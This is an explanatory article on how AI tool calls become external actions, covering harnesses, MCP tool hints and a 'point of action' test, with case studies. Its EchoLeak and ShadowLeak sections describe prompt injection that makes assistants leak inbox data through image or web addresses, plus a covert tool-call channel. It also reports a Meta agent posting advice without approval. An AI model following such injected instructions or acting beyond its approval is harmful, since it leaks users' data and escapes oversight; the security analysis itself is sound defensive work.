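# How an AI model's output becomes an external action: tool calls, permissions and logs

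## How a model asks for an action

A language model is a trained system that takes in text, and often images, and produces text. Companies connect these models to email accounts, payment services, cloud servers and code repositories. The model still only produces text, and an email goes out only when another program or a person acts on that text, although people commonly speak of the model sending the email or paying the bill. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Google gives the same account to developers who use its Gemini models, and labels running the function as the developer's responsibility.

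A short chain of software connects the model's text to its effect, and different parties often run different parts of it. For example, a firm might use an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. The *model* usually runs on the computers of the company that sells access to it, though a firm can host a model itself if the developer has published its weights (the numbers that training produced). The firm runs the *harness*, the ordinary software that builds the model's input, reads its output and runs functions. Some sources call this scaffolding, and developer documentation often calls it "your application". A *tool* is one function that the harness offers the model, such as looking up an invoice or sending a payment. The *receiving system* carries out the request, and in this example it is the payment system that the bank runs. The word *agent* refers to a model that a harness runs in a loop with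 tools, so that it can take several steps towards a goal.

### One call, step by step

Before the model produces any output, the developer writes a *schema* for each tool. It gives the tool's name, a plain-language explanation of what it does, and a list of its inputs with their types. Schemas are usually written in JSON, which stores data as named fields in plain text. A schema for the payment tool might require an account, an amount that must be a number, and a currency from a fixed list. The code that makes the payment stays with the firm and is not part of the schema.

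The harness sends the schemas to the model's provider together with the user's request, and the provider's software turns them into text for the model. OpenAI's guide to function calling (another name for tool calling) explains that the company inserts them into the system message, the block of standing instructions in the model's input, where they take up space and cost money like any other input. Anthropic's *Define tools* describes a similar arrangement. The model's only information about a tool therefore comes from its training and the description somebody wrote.

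The model generates either an ordinary answer or a *tool call*, which names a tool and gives arguments for it. Like an ordinary answer, a tool call begins as text. Anthropic's published prompt wording mentions that software parses the output with regular expressions, which match patterns of characters. The developer receives the parsed result as a structured block with a name, arguments and an identifier, along with a field that gives the reason the model stopped generating (`tool_use`, in Anthropic's case). One response can contain several calls, and OpenAI advises developers to write their software on the assumption that every response will.

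The tool call has no external effect until the harness runs the matching function. The harness first reads the block and checks that the name belongs to a tool it has and that the arguments fit the schema. In one of OpenAI's code samples, the program runs the weather function if the name is `get_weather`, runs the email function with the recipient and body from the call if the name is `send_email`, and raises an error for any other name. A developer who wants a person to approve certain calls puts that check after the harness reads the call and before it runs the function.

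The function runs, in this case sending a request to the bank, and the harness packages whatever comes back as a result. The harness then sends the model a new request containing the original messages, the model's call and the result. The model responds with either another call or a final answer. Anthropic describes this process as a "while" loop in which the harness keeps running tools and returning results as long as the model's stop reason is `tool_use`.

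In that last step, the model has no direct view of the bank, only the text that the harness returned, and the developer decides what that text contains. OpenAI's guide includes a sample answer in which the model gives the temperatures in Paris and Bogotá and adds, "I've sent that email to Bob." The sentence about Bob is based on the returned text, so the model could have written the same sentence if the email function had reported success before the mail server accepted the message.

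### A payment call in JSON

Here is an invented call to the payment tool, in the format that Anthropic's documentation uses:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_7Qm2",
  "name": "send_payment",
  "input": {
    "payee_account": "EXAMPLE-4471",
    "amount": 1840,
    "currency": "GBP",
    "reference": "Invoice 2217"
  }
}
```

The harness runs the function and returns this:

```json
{
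  "type": "tool_result",
  "tool_use_id": "call_7Qm2",
  "content": "Payment accepted, bank reference P-90313"
}
```

In the first block, the model supplied the name `send_payment` and the four lines under `input`. The provider's software added the `type` label when it turned the model's text into a structured block. The `id` is the *call identifier*, which is used to match a result to its call. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* defines this purpose but doesn't specify which component generates the identifier; this example assumes the provider's software does. The harness created the whole second block, copying the identifier from the first and composing the `content` line from the bank's reply.

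The harness built the message to the bank separately from both blocks. It added things the model never produced, such as the key that the bank accepts as proof of authority and perhaps the account to debit. OpenAI advises in its guide that if an application already knows which order a customer wants refunded, the refund tool should have no field for the order number, and the code should fill it in. This is sensible because it gives the model one less thing to get wrong, but it also means that the model's call can leave out part of the request that was sent. If the refund went to the wrong order, the mistake is in the code, and nobody will find it by reading the model's output.

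### What a valid call establishes

Models sometimes produce malformed calls. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* gives two typical faults, which are sending the text "2" where the function needs the number 2 and leaving out a required field. A harness can catch such a call and return an error message instead of running it. According to Anthropic, Claude will then retry two or three times with corrections. A record of the model's output may therefore show three payment calls when the harness ran only the last.

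Both OpenAI and Anthropic offer a strict mode that prevents most of this. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that as the model generates its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, the software allows only tokens that fit the schema. The arguments then always have the right fields and types. OpenAI describes a model's adherence to the schema without strict mode as "best effort".

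Strict mode guarantees only the form of the request. The payment call above would pass even if the account belonged to a fraudster, the amount had an extra zero, or the firm had already paid invoice 2217 last week. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a function called `toggle_light` with two true-or-false inputs, `on` and `off`. A call that sets both to true satisfies the schema but makes no sense. Some tools have hardly any form to check. OpenAI's "custom tools" accept free text, and the guide's example executes whatever Python code the model's output contains. The developer can restrict the text with a grammar, a set of rules for what counts as valid, but this also constrains only the form.

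Valid JSON also doesn't show that anything ran. Suppose the harness carries out one payment call, refuses a second and loses a third in a crash. The three blocks can be identical except for their identifiers. Finding out what happened to each call requires the result the harness returned, the harness's own records or the bank's records.

### Tools that read and tools that change something

Google Cloud's *Introduction to function calling* divides the uses of tools into fetching data and taking action. Looking up an invoice doesn't change it, while calling `send_payment` moves money. Anthropic's guidance describes the second group with a programming term, actions with *side effects*, and gives sending an email, writing a file and updating a record as examples. This distinction is a good first filter for someone tracing what an agent did, because a long run may contain hundreds of calls, of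 which perhaps only a handful could have changed anything.

The division between tools that read information and tools that change it is only approximate. A shell tool, which runs typed commands on a computer, can list files with one command and delete them with the next, so one has to read the arguments, not just the tool's name, to know what a call will do. Reading can also have outside effects. A web search sends its query to the search engine's operator, so if the query contains a supplier's bank details, those details have left the firm even though the tool has changed no records.

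### Where the tool runs

Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes tools mainly by where their code runs. *Client tools* run in the customer's own software. They include functions that customers define themselves, which Anthropic says account for the vast majority of tool-use traffic. Anthropic also publishes schemas for some common operations, such as running shell commands, editing files and controlling a desktop, and has trained Claude on these schemas, which makes the calls more reliable. The customer's software still runs these tools, even though Anthropic designed them.

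*Server tools* are executed by the provider. Anthropic's include web search, web page fetching and code execution in the company's own environment. The loop is the same, but it runs inside the provider's infrastructure, and a single customer request can trigger several searches or code runs before any response comes back. The response lists what ran in blocks labeled `server_tool_use`, and execution has usually finished by the time the customer's software receives them.

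If the model calls a server tool and a client tool in the same batch, Anthropic's software does not run the server tool until the customer has returned the client tool's result. The initial response therefore contains a `server_tool_use` block with no result beside it. Anyone who later counts every `server_tool_use` block as an execution will count some calls that had not yet run.

Who holds the record of a tool call depends largely on where the tool runs. A client tool runs on systems the customer controls, and those systems record what it did only to the extent that the developer chose to log it. The provider receives the schema, the call and the returned result, which can show what the model requested and what the harness reported back, but not what the harness did in between. With a server tool, the customer has only what the provider included in the response, and the provider holds any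 fuller record of the execution. The customer also usually can't inspect a server tool call before it runs, because it made its decision earlier, when it enabled the tool.

### The Model Context Protocol

Sometimes neither the customer nor the model's provider runs the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project puts downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. Whoever wants to offer tools runs an MCP *server*. The harness contains an MCP *client*, which sends the server a `tools/list` request to get the schemas and a `tools/call` request, with a name and arguments, to run a tool. The model's output goes to the client, and only the client contacts the server.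 If an outside company operates the server, that company holds a further set of records. The current version of the protocol, released by the project on 28 July 2026, includes the client application's identity in each request, so a server that logs its requests can at least record which application sent them.

An MCP server can attach *hints* about a tool's behaviour to the schema. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines four. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that changes nothing, and `destructiveHint` marks one that may delete or overwrite things rather than only add them. `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect, and `openWorldHint` means that the tool interacts with an open-ended set of outside parties, as web search does. If a hint is missing, the client should assume the worse case, so it should treat an unlabelled tool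 as one that can change and destroy things. Clients most often use the hints to decide when to ask a person for confirmation. For example, a client might run a read-only tool from a trusted server immediately but ask before running a destructive one.

A hint does not restrict what a tool can do, because the server's developer writes it and no part of the protocol checks it against the code. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project concedes that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. A label can also be wrong by mistake, for instance when a developer adds a delete option to an old tool and forgets to update the label. When the hints were still a proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered what use a client could make of a flag it cannot trust. Under the compromise, which the Model Context Protocol's *Tools*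 (2026) retains, clients must treat these labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. That seems a fair answer for a firm that runs its own servers and knows who wrote the labels, but it is much less useful to someone who has installed a stranger's server from the internet. For guarantees, the project points developers to controls outside the label, such as network restrictions or a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. In the invoice example, a view-only bank login would stop a mislabelled tool from making a payment.

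## Finding the point at which output becomes action

When a firm's AI assistant pays a supplier, several events occur between the model's text and the money leaving the account. The *point of action* is the event after which the outside effect follows unless someone intervenes. Before that point, a crash or refusal on the firm's side prevents the payment.

### The stages and the stopping test

We can find the point by asking, for each event in turn, whether the effect would still have followed if the model, the harness and any person who still had a decision to make had all stopped just after that event. The receiving system keeps running and processes whatever has already reached it. The answers for the payment are as follows.

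| Stage | What has happened | Would the payment still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | The model has produced the text of the call | No |
| Parsed | Software has turned the text into a structured block and matched it to a tool | No |
| Permitted | A rule or a person has allowed the call | No |
| Dispatched | The harness has sent the request to the bank | Only if the bank receives and accepts it |
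| Accepted | The bank has taken on the request | Yes |
| Effective | The money has moved | It already has |
| No longer reversible | Nobody can cancel or undo the payment | It already has |

The answer becomes a definite yes when the bank accepts the request, so acceptance is the payment's point of action. Dispatch is the last event the firm controls, but the request can still get lost or the bank can reject it. If the connection drops just after dispatch, the firm may not know whether the bank received the request and will have to ask.

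An approval shows that someone authorised a payment, but the firm needs other evidence to show that the payment went out. If a manager clicks "Allow" and the harness crashes a second later, no money moves. People can mistake the approval for the action because it is often the last thing a person does. Some receiving systems also require two calls, one to create a payment and another to release it. If the bank accepts the first call but the harness stops before making the second, the payment stays unreleased, so the action happens when the bank accepts the second call.

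When a harness has no approval step, a finished call usually leads to the payment, because everything after the call is automatic. But the harness can still crash, reject the arguments or hit a spending limit before the payment is made. The test counts the harness among the things that stop so that it gives the right answer in those cases too.

The last row of the table gives the *point of no return*, the moment after which nobody can cancel or undo the effect. It can come well after the point of action. For example, if a bank accepts a payment on Monday for execution on Friday, the firm has most of a week to cancel it. When a password is leaked, the two points coincide, because nobody can make the recipient forget it.

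The stages don't always come in this order, and they aren't always separate. With a provider's web search tool, permission comes first, when the customer enables the tool. When a harness deletes a file on its own machine, dispatch, acceptance and effect are practically one event.

### Tools, commands and clicks

When a model calls a named tool, its output normally becomes an action when the receiving system accepts the request, but that request may do less than the tool's name suggests. A tool called `send_email` might only save a draft. Microsoft (2025), in an account of how it protects its AI assistants from attack, gives the example of "Draft with Copilot" in Outlook, where the model writes an email but the user has to approve the text and click Send. Until then, nothing is sent, even if a record of the model's output shows a finished draft.

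A single tool call can carry out many actions if it runs a shell command or a program the model wrote. Suppose a call runs a script that pays 200 suppliers one by one. The *transcript*, the record of what the model was given and what it produced, shows one call, but the bank accepts 200 requests, each with its own point of action. If someone stops the script halfway through, about 100 payments still go ahead.

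A command can also run after the agent that issued it has stopped. If an agent schedules a deletion for Friday night, the computer will delete the files even if the firm shuts the agent down on Monday. The computer's scheduler is then the receiving system, and the output becomes an action when the scheduler stores the job, days before any file disappears.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an agent that had SSH access to a user's machine, so it could log in remotely and run commands. The agent made unintended changes that left the computer unusable. The paper also points out that an agent may not see all the logs from the code it runs, so anyone investigating such a case has to examine the commands, and often the machine as well, to find the change that did the damage.

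Some agents operate a browser or desktop as a person would. The harness sends the model a screenshot, the model responds with a call such as "click at 640, 412", and the harness moves the pointer there and clicks. Filling in a payment form this way might take 30 calls, 29 of which change nothing outside the browser. Output becomes action when the website accepts the form after the click on the Pay button. The call for that click looks like the others because its effect depends on what was on the screen at those coordinates, so a log of clicks without screenshots is nearly useless for identifying it. Some websites also save each field as it is filled in, so their operators receive the data before anyone submits the form.

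### Output that other software picks up

Software often acts on a model's output even when the model has called no tool. For example, one program may save the model's text in a file that a second program reads as its settings. The point of action depends on what starts the second program. If it reads the file automatically every hour, the point of action is when the file is saved, because the effect follows without any further step. If an employee has to start it, the point of action is when the employee starts the program.

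If the second program is also an AI agent, nobody can be sure in advance whether its model will act on the text. It therefore makes more sense to say that output becomes action when a receiving system accepts the second agent's request, and to treat the first agent's text as one of the causes.

A chat window is another program that processes output. If an answer contains an image's web address, the window requests the image to display it, and the request sends the whole address to the image's server. An attacker can exploit this through *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if they came from its user. The instructions tell the model to put private data in the image's address. Microsoft lists this as a known way to steal data through an assistant. The list also includes links with data in their addresses, which work only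 if the user clicks them, and tools that can publish data directly.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, has had both the link problem and the image problem. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that came to light in February 2024. A malicious email led Copilot to search the user's inbox and produce a link that contained what it found in invisible characters. The data weren't sent until the user clicked the link, so the click was the point of action. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024.

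### EchoLeak: data leaving without a send

EchoLeak, a later flaw in the same product, required no click. The security firm Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. In the attack described in *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with other material for the answer, even if the employee has never opened it. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives the example of an email that mentions staff onboarding, which Copilot finds when the employee asks about onboarding.

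Copilot's answer then includes an image whose address contains confidential information. When the chat window displays the answer, it requests the image and sends the information with the request. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so an investigator who searched its tool calls for a sent message would have found nothing. The employee would have seen what looked like a broken image.

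Under the stopping test, the point of action was the window's request. If the employee's computer had lost power after the model finished the answer but before the window displayed it, the data would have stayed inside the company. Once the window had sent its request, switching the computer off would have been too late. The request went first to a Microsoft service that the window had permission to contact, and that service then contacted the attacker's server. The disclosure was irreversible when the request reached that server a moment later. Whether the server returned a picture or an error made no difference, because the address itself contained the data.

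The public vulnerability entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), fits this account. In it, Microsoft describes the flaw as "AI command injection" that lets an attacker disclose information over a network. The entry lists the flaw under a category for output that a downstream component uses without proper neutralisation. Microsoft scored the severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database at 7.5. Both scores assume no user interaction, which is correct in that nobody had to click or open anything, though nothing would have leaked until the employee asked Copilot a question. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the entry appeared in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

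*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar demonstration, ShadowLeak, in which researchers targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research agent after connecting it to a Gmail account. Hidden instructions in an email led the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox and visit a web address that contained the data. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in all of their repeated tests. The agent's browsing ran on the provider's side, so the request might never have shown up in the user's browser or in the company's monitoring of its own computers. An investigator who checked what the chat window fetched, as one would for EchoLeak, could therefore find nothing.

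### Advice that a person follows

If a person carries out a model's suggestion, the output becomes an action when that person acts. An incident at Meta in March 2026 is a good test of this, because the agent involved also acted on its own.

As The Information first reported from internal documents, a Meta software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. According to Slashdot, which quotes The Verge, only the engineer who had requested the analysis should have seen it. An employee then followed the advice, which was wrong, and for about two hours unauthorised employees could access sensitive company and user data. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident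 at Meta* reports that a spokesperson said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the access.

The forum post and the data exposure are separate effects, each with its own point of action. The post took effect when the forum accepted it, without human approval. If Meta had shut the agent down just after that, the bad advice would have remained on the forum, but the data would not have been exposed. The exposure happened only after the employee acted on the advice.

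Some published accounts understate what the agent did, and others overstate it. Tracy Clayton, a Meta spokesperson, told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", in a statement reproduced in NDTV's *Rogue AI Agent At Meta Exposes Sensitive Data, Triggers 2nd-Highest Security Severity Alert*. That is fair about the exposure but understates the post, because publishing an answer without permission is an action, and without it the employee might never have seen the advice. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026), goes straight from the agent acting "without approval" to the exposure without mentioning the employee, so a reader could easily conclude that the agent had opened the data itself. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* gets the sequence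 right, describing first the agent's post and then what the employee reportedly did next.

Clayton also said that the engineer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. That may be true, but the point at which output becomes action doesn't depend on how carefully the person thought. Even when someone pastes a chatbot's commands into a terminal without reading them, nothing runs until they press Enter.

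### Words that a company shows a customer

Some text has consequences simply because a customer sees it. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, describes an example. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer was wrong, and it linked to a page stating that the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt booked a flight to Toronto the same day and a return flight five days later, and then could not get the partial refund.

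Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on that website. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, 650.88 of it in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

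The false answer was enough to start all this, even though the chatbot did not change a booking or pay a refund. The airline had made its statement once the words appeared on Moffatt's screen, and shutting the chatbot down a second later would not have withdrawn it. If the effect in question is the false statement, the output became an action when it was displayed.

Moffatt's financial loss is a separate effect, and its point of action is the booking, much as the employee's act was the point of action for Meta's exposure. To find negligent misrepresentation, the tribunal needed a duty of care, a careless and misleading statement, reasonable reliance on that statement by the customer, and damage as a result. The airline was liable even though Moffatt made the bookings, because it owed its customers reasonable care in what it told them. The point of action therefore helps to establish what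 each party did, but it doesn't settle who is responsible.

The decision carries limited legal weight. In a message to a legal mailing list, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analyses the problem only superficially. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not establish that a language model wrote the answer. This hardly matters for locating the point of action, since the customer reads the same words whatever software produced them.

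### Long chains of small steps

An agent may take hundreds of small steps before anything goes wrong, so singling one out can seem arbitrary. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) argues that an incident involving an agent spans a sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses, whereas one involving an older AI system might consist of a single input and output. The paper calls for incident reports to describe the whole trajectory. Ezell and colleagues likewise attribute incidents to a chain of causes, some of which go back to how a developer trained or designed the system.

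These are good reasons to report more than one event, but they don't show that there is no point of action. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a prompt injection that makes an agent send a user's private information to a third party. The developer may have failed to clean the agent's inputs for months, and the malicious web page may have been online for weeks. The information still left in a particular request, which the stopping test will identify.

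The test also works when the harm requires several steps. Suppose an agent makes a folder public on Monday and saves the payroll file in it on Tuesday. The file stays private until Tuesday's step opens it to anyone, so that step is the point of action. An account that mentioned only Tuesday would leave out Monday's step, which was probably the worse mistake. An agent's memory, the notes some harnesses keep between sessions, can make the gap between steps much longer. A false instruction saved in March might lead to a payment in June, but saving it moves no money, and there would be no payment if the harness never ran again.

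The objection does hold when the harm accumulates over many steps. Microsoft describes a *covert channel*, in which an attacker can observe whether an agent calls a certain tool and learns one bit, a yes or a no, each time. Twenty such answers can distinguish just over a million possibilities, enough to identify a six-digit PIN. After 10 answers the attacker still has nearly a thousand candidates, and after 19 about two. The PIN therefore leaks over twenty separate points of action, one for each bit, rather than at a single moment.

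Overspending in small amounts and flooding a supplier with emails raise the same difficulty. An investigator can still list each point at which output became action and pick a threshold, such as the payment that took the total over the firm's monthly limit. That threshold comes from the firm's own rules, so a different limit would mean a different payment.

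## When an email, payment, system change or deployment has happened

A model's payment request becomes an action when the bank accepts it. Mail servers, databases and code hosts also accept requests, but they signal acceptance in different ways, and how long someone can still cancel varies even more.

### Email

An email starts as a draft. The mail program may save the draft on the provider's server, but no server tries to deliver it yet. At *submission*, the program sends the message to the sender's mail server. That server finds the server that accepts mail for the recipient's address and sends the message there, sometimes through other servers. *Delivery* happens when the last server puts the message in the recipient's mailbox.

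*RFC 5321* (Klensin, 2008) defines the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), which mail servers use to exchange messages. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the standard, has approved a revision, but it was still awaiting publication in spring 2026 (IETF, *Revision of core Email specifications (emailcore)*).

Under these rules, the sending computer ends the message with a line containing only a full stop, and the receiving server answers with a three-digit code. The code 250 means that the server is "accepting responsibility for delivering or relaying the message". It must then deliver the message, keep trying if the problem is temporary, or notify the sender that delivery failed. If the code begins with 4 or 5, the server must not deliver the message, and responsibility stays with the sender. Few other receiving systems specify this clearly when responsibility passes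 to them.

The point of action is therefore the 250 reply from the first mail server, usually the one the sender's provider runs. If the harness crashes a second later, the email still goes out. The point of no return can come much later. When a server can't reach the recipient's server, Klensin recommends that it wait at least 30 minutes between attempts and keep trying for at least four or five days. An administrator can delete the message from the queue during that time. Once the recipient's server has returned its own 250, the sender has normally lost control of the message. Some office systems can still recall an email to a colleague, because the same organisation runs both mailboxes.

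A 250 reply doesn't prove that anyone received the email. A server that can deliver a message to only some of its recipients must still reply with a 250 and report the failures afterwards. Klensin also accepts that servers sometimes discard suspected spam without telling the sender.

The recipient's copy of an email lists the servers it passed through. Each server adds a "Received" line at the top with the time and the name and network address of the computer that sent it the message. Servers may not change or delete existing lines, but a forger can insert false earlier lines before sending the message, so the most reliable line is the one the recipient's own server added.

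Many mail programs also offer an "undo send" button. They hold the message for a few seconds before submitting it, up to 30 in Gmail, and the button cancels it during that time. If the timer runs in the user's browser, a browser crash during the delay stops the email, so the point of action is the end of the delay. If the timer runs on the provider's server, the email goes out despite the crash, so the point of action is when the server accepts the click on Send. The user may see "Message sent" in both cases.

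### The AI Village email to Rob Pike

On 25 December 2025, an AI agent sent a thank-you email to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language. The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and belonged to AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage that gives agents computers, Google accounts and open-ended goals while the public watches. The goal that day was to do random acts of kindness. Pike responded furiously on the social network Bluesky.

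The programmer Simon Willison used public data to work out what had happened, as he explains in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025). The project's replay page loads what look like full transcripts into the visitor's browser. He saved everything the page loaded and had an AI coding tool extract the entries about Pike.

The agent had found Pike's address by adding `.patch` to the web address of one of his code contributions on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It then wrote the email in Gmail's ordinary web page and posted four progress reports, with times in UTC:

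| Time | What the agent reported |
|---|---|
| 18:37:38 | Address typed; email not sent |
| 18:39:29 | Subject typed; email not sent |
| 18:42:26 | Body typed; Send not clicked; 58 messages in the Sent folder |
| 18:43:34 | Send clicked; "Message sent" displayed; 59 messages in the Sent folder |

If the harness had stopped at any of the first three reports, Pike would have received nothing. The action happened in the 68 seconds between the last two reports, when Gmail accepted the request that followed the click. The reports contain no 250 reply because the agent's browser sent an ordinary web request to Google, whose servers handled the mail. The "Message sent" notice is weaker evidence than a 250 reply because an undo delay might still have been running when it appeared.

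These entries are also the agent's own account of what it did, which can be wrong. Here Pike's copy supports that account. His screenshot shows 5:43 AM, which is 18:43 UTC on a clock eleven hours ahead, such as Sydney's in December. The agent's last report includes a Gmail timestamp of 10:43 AM, which is the same time in California.

Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, responded that the team had since instructed the agents not to send unsolicited emails. Willison at first thought disabling their email accounts would be better, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register for free webmail. Either measure could affect only later emails.

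### Payments

A card payment has four stages. The buyer first gives the shop an order and card details (the *instruction*). The shop's payment company then asks the card's issuer for *authorisation*, and if the issuer agrees, it sets the amount aside so that the cardholder can't spend it elsewhere. The shop then requests the money (*capture*), and the funds move between the banks (*settlement*), usually a day or more later. A hotel may authorise a card at check-in and capture the payment at check-out, while many online shops do both at once.

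The point of action depends on which side the agent works for. If the buyer's agent places an order, the point of action is when the shop accepts it, because the shop's systems do the rest. If the agent works for a shop that captures payments separately from authorising them, the customer's money doesn't move until the payment company accepts the capture request. A transcript that ends at "payment authorised" therefore doesn't show that the shop took any money. If the shop never captures the payment, the hold on the customer's money lapses, typically after several days. The hold is still an effect, because the customer has less money to spend until it lapses.

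Different kinds of payment also leave very different amounts of time to correct a mistake.

| Payment | What the payer can do after the point of action | Usual point of no return |
|---|---|---|
| Card | Ask the shop to cancel or refund, or dispute the charge through the card's issuer | End of the dispute period, often months later |
| Scheduled bank transfer | Cancel it before the bank's deadline | The deadline |
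| Instant bank transfer | Ask the bank to request the money back | Seconds after acceptance |
| Blockchain transfer | Ask the recipient to send it back | Seconds to minutes, depending on the network |

A refund is a second payment in the opposite direction, so the first one stays on the record. Card disputes work because the card companies' rules let the card issuer take money back from the shop's bank. Bank transfers generally have no equally strong mechanism. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, an article for the cryptocurrency outlet ChainCatcher, contrasts blockchains with a traditional system that offers card refunds, transfer reversals and appeals. The contrast is fair for cards but overstates how easily bank transfers can be reversed. Money sent instantly to the wrong account can be very hard to recover, though the bank knows whose account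 it is, so the payer has someone to pursue.

A *blockchain* is a ledger that many computers maintain together. To make a transfer, wallet software signs it with a private key, a secret number that proves control of the funds, and sends it to one of these computers. The network checks the signature and the balance, then adds the transfer to the ledger. It cannot check whether the amount was a mistake, and normally no operator can reverse an entry. Solana AI's *Open Infrastructure for Intelligence*, a promotional page for the Solana blockchain, claims that a payment settles in about 200 milliseconds. Even if it took ten seconds, nobody could realistically step in.

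Each payment method leaves a record outside the AI system. Banks and payment companies keep private records, usually with a reference number for each transaction. The ledger of a public blockchain such as Solana is open to anyone.

### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

In February 2026 Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde a Solana wallet containing about $50,000 of SOL, the network's currency, and an account on X. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR and gave the agent's wallet about 5% of the supply. The agent began regularly sending small amounts of the token to people who begged for money.

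On 22 February, an X user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment. According to Chloe, the agent sent him 52,439,283 tokens at 16:32 UTC instead of the intended amount of about 52,439. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes.

The agent's wallet software had to sign the transfer and send it to the network. Once the network had received it, shutting down the agent would not have stopped the transfer, which became irreversible almost immediately. The recipient could have returned the tokens voluntarily, but Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* found no indication that anyone had reversed the transfer.

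The amount sent was a thousand times the amount reportedly intended, and an X user suggested that the agent had misread the token's decimal places. Blockchains store amounts as whole numbers of very small units, so software has to put the decimal point in the right place. SOL uses nine decimal places and many Solana tokens use six, so mixing them up produces a thousandfold error.

Pash attributes the transfer to the agent losing track of its wallet balance. He writes in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, posted under the name pashpashpash, that a tool name longer than the 200-character limit had made the previous session impossible to load. He started a new session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old conversations. The agent relearned from them that it gave tokens away, but not that it already held 52 million of them. It bought about $300 worth, checked its balance only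 afterwards, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it all. The framework normally prompts the agent to save important facts before a long conversation is shortened, but a crash skips that step.

In their simplest forms, the two explanations are hard to reconcile. Pash and SolanaFloor both report that the agent sent its entire holding. If it had meant to send 52,439 tokens and an error had multiplied the amount by a thousand, the result would have matched that holding only by coincidence. The figure of 52,439 is plausible as a target, because at the reported values 4 SOL would have bought between 38,000 and 67,000 tokens. But someone may have calculated it by dividing the amount sent by a thousand.

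A combination of the two would avoid the coincidence. In *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar*, the Ukrainian technology site ITC.ua mentions a user's suggestion that software had read millions of tokens as thousands. If the balance tool had made that mistake, it would have reported about 52,439 tokens, roughly what 4 SOL would buy, and the agent could have sent the whole balance with no sign of an error. This contradicts Pash's statement that the agent saw 52 million. The text that the balance tool returned would show which account is right.

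The blockchain record shows the amount, the time, both wallets, the balance before and after, and how many tokens the agent had bought just beforehand, so it can confirm whether the transfer emptied the wallet. To find out why the agent chose that amount, an investigator would also need the transcript and the harness's code. If the tool call specified 52,439 tokens and the signed transfer contained 52,439,283, the fault was in the software between them. If the call already contained the larger number, the fault came earlier.

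The record also can't show whether the transfer was a mistake, because a deliberate gift would look the same on the blockchain. The signature proves only that someone or something with access to the private key authorised the transfer. SolanaFloor reports that traders wondered whether it was a publicity stunt, and trading fees and renewed interest in the token did reportedly push the wallet's value above $300,000.

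Reported values for the tokens range from $250,000 to $450,000. ITC.ua attributes the difference to timing, saying the tokens were worth about $250,000 when the agent sent them and $442,000 after publicity had raised the price. ForkLog reports that the agent's own post also used the lower figure, calling the gift "a quarter million dollars". But SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer, and Pash puts it at roughly $450,000. All these figures multiply the number of tokens by a market price that nobody could have obtained for so many at once, and the recipient reportedly got about $40,000.

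### Deletions and other system changes

Changes to a computer system include altering a setting, giving someone access and deleting data. Deletion needs the most care because systems differ so much in when they destroy the data.

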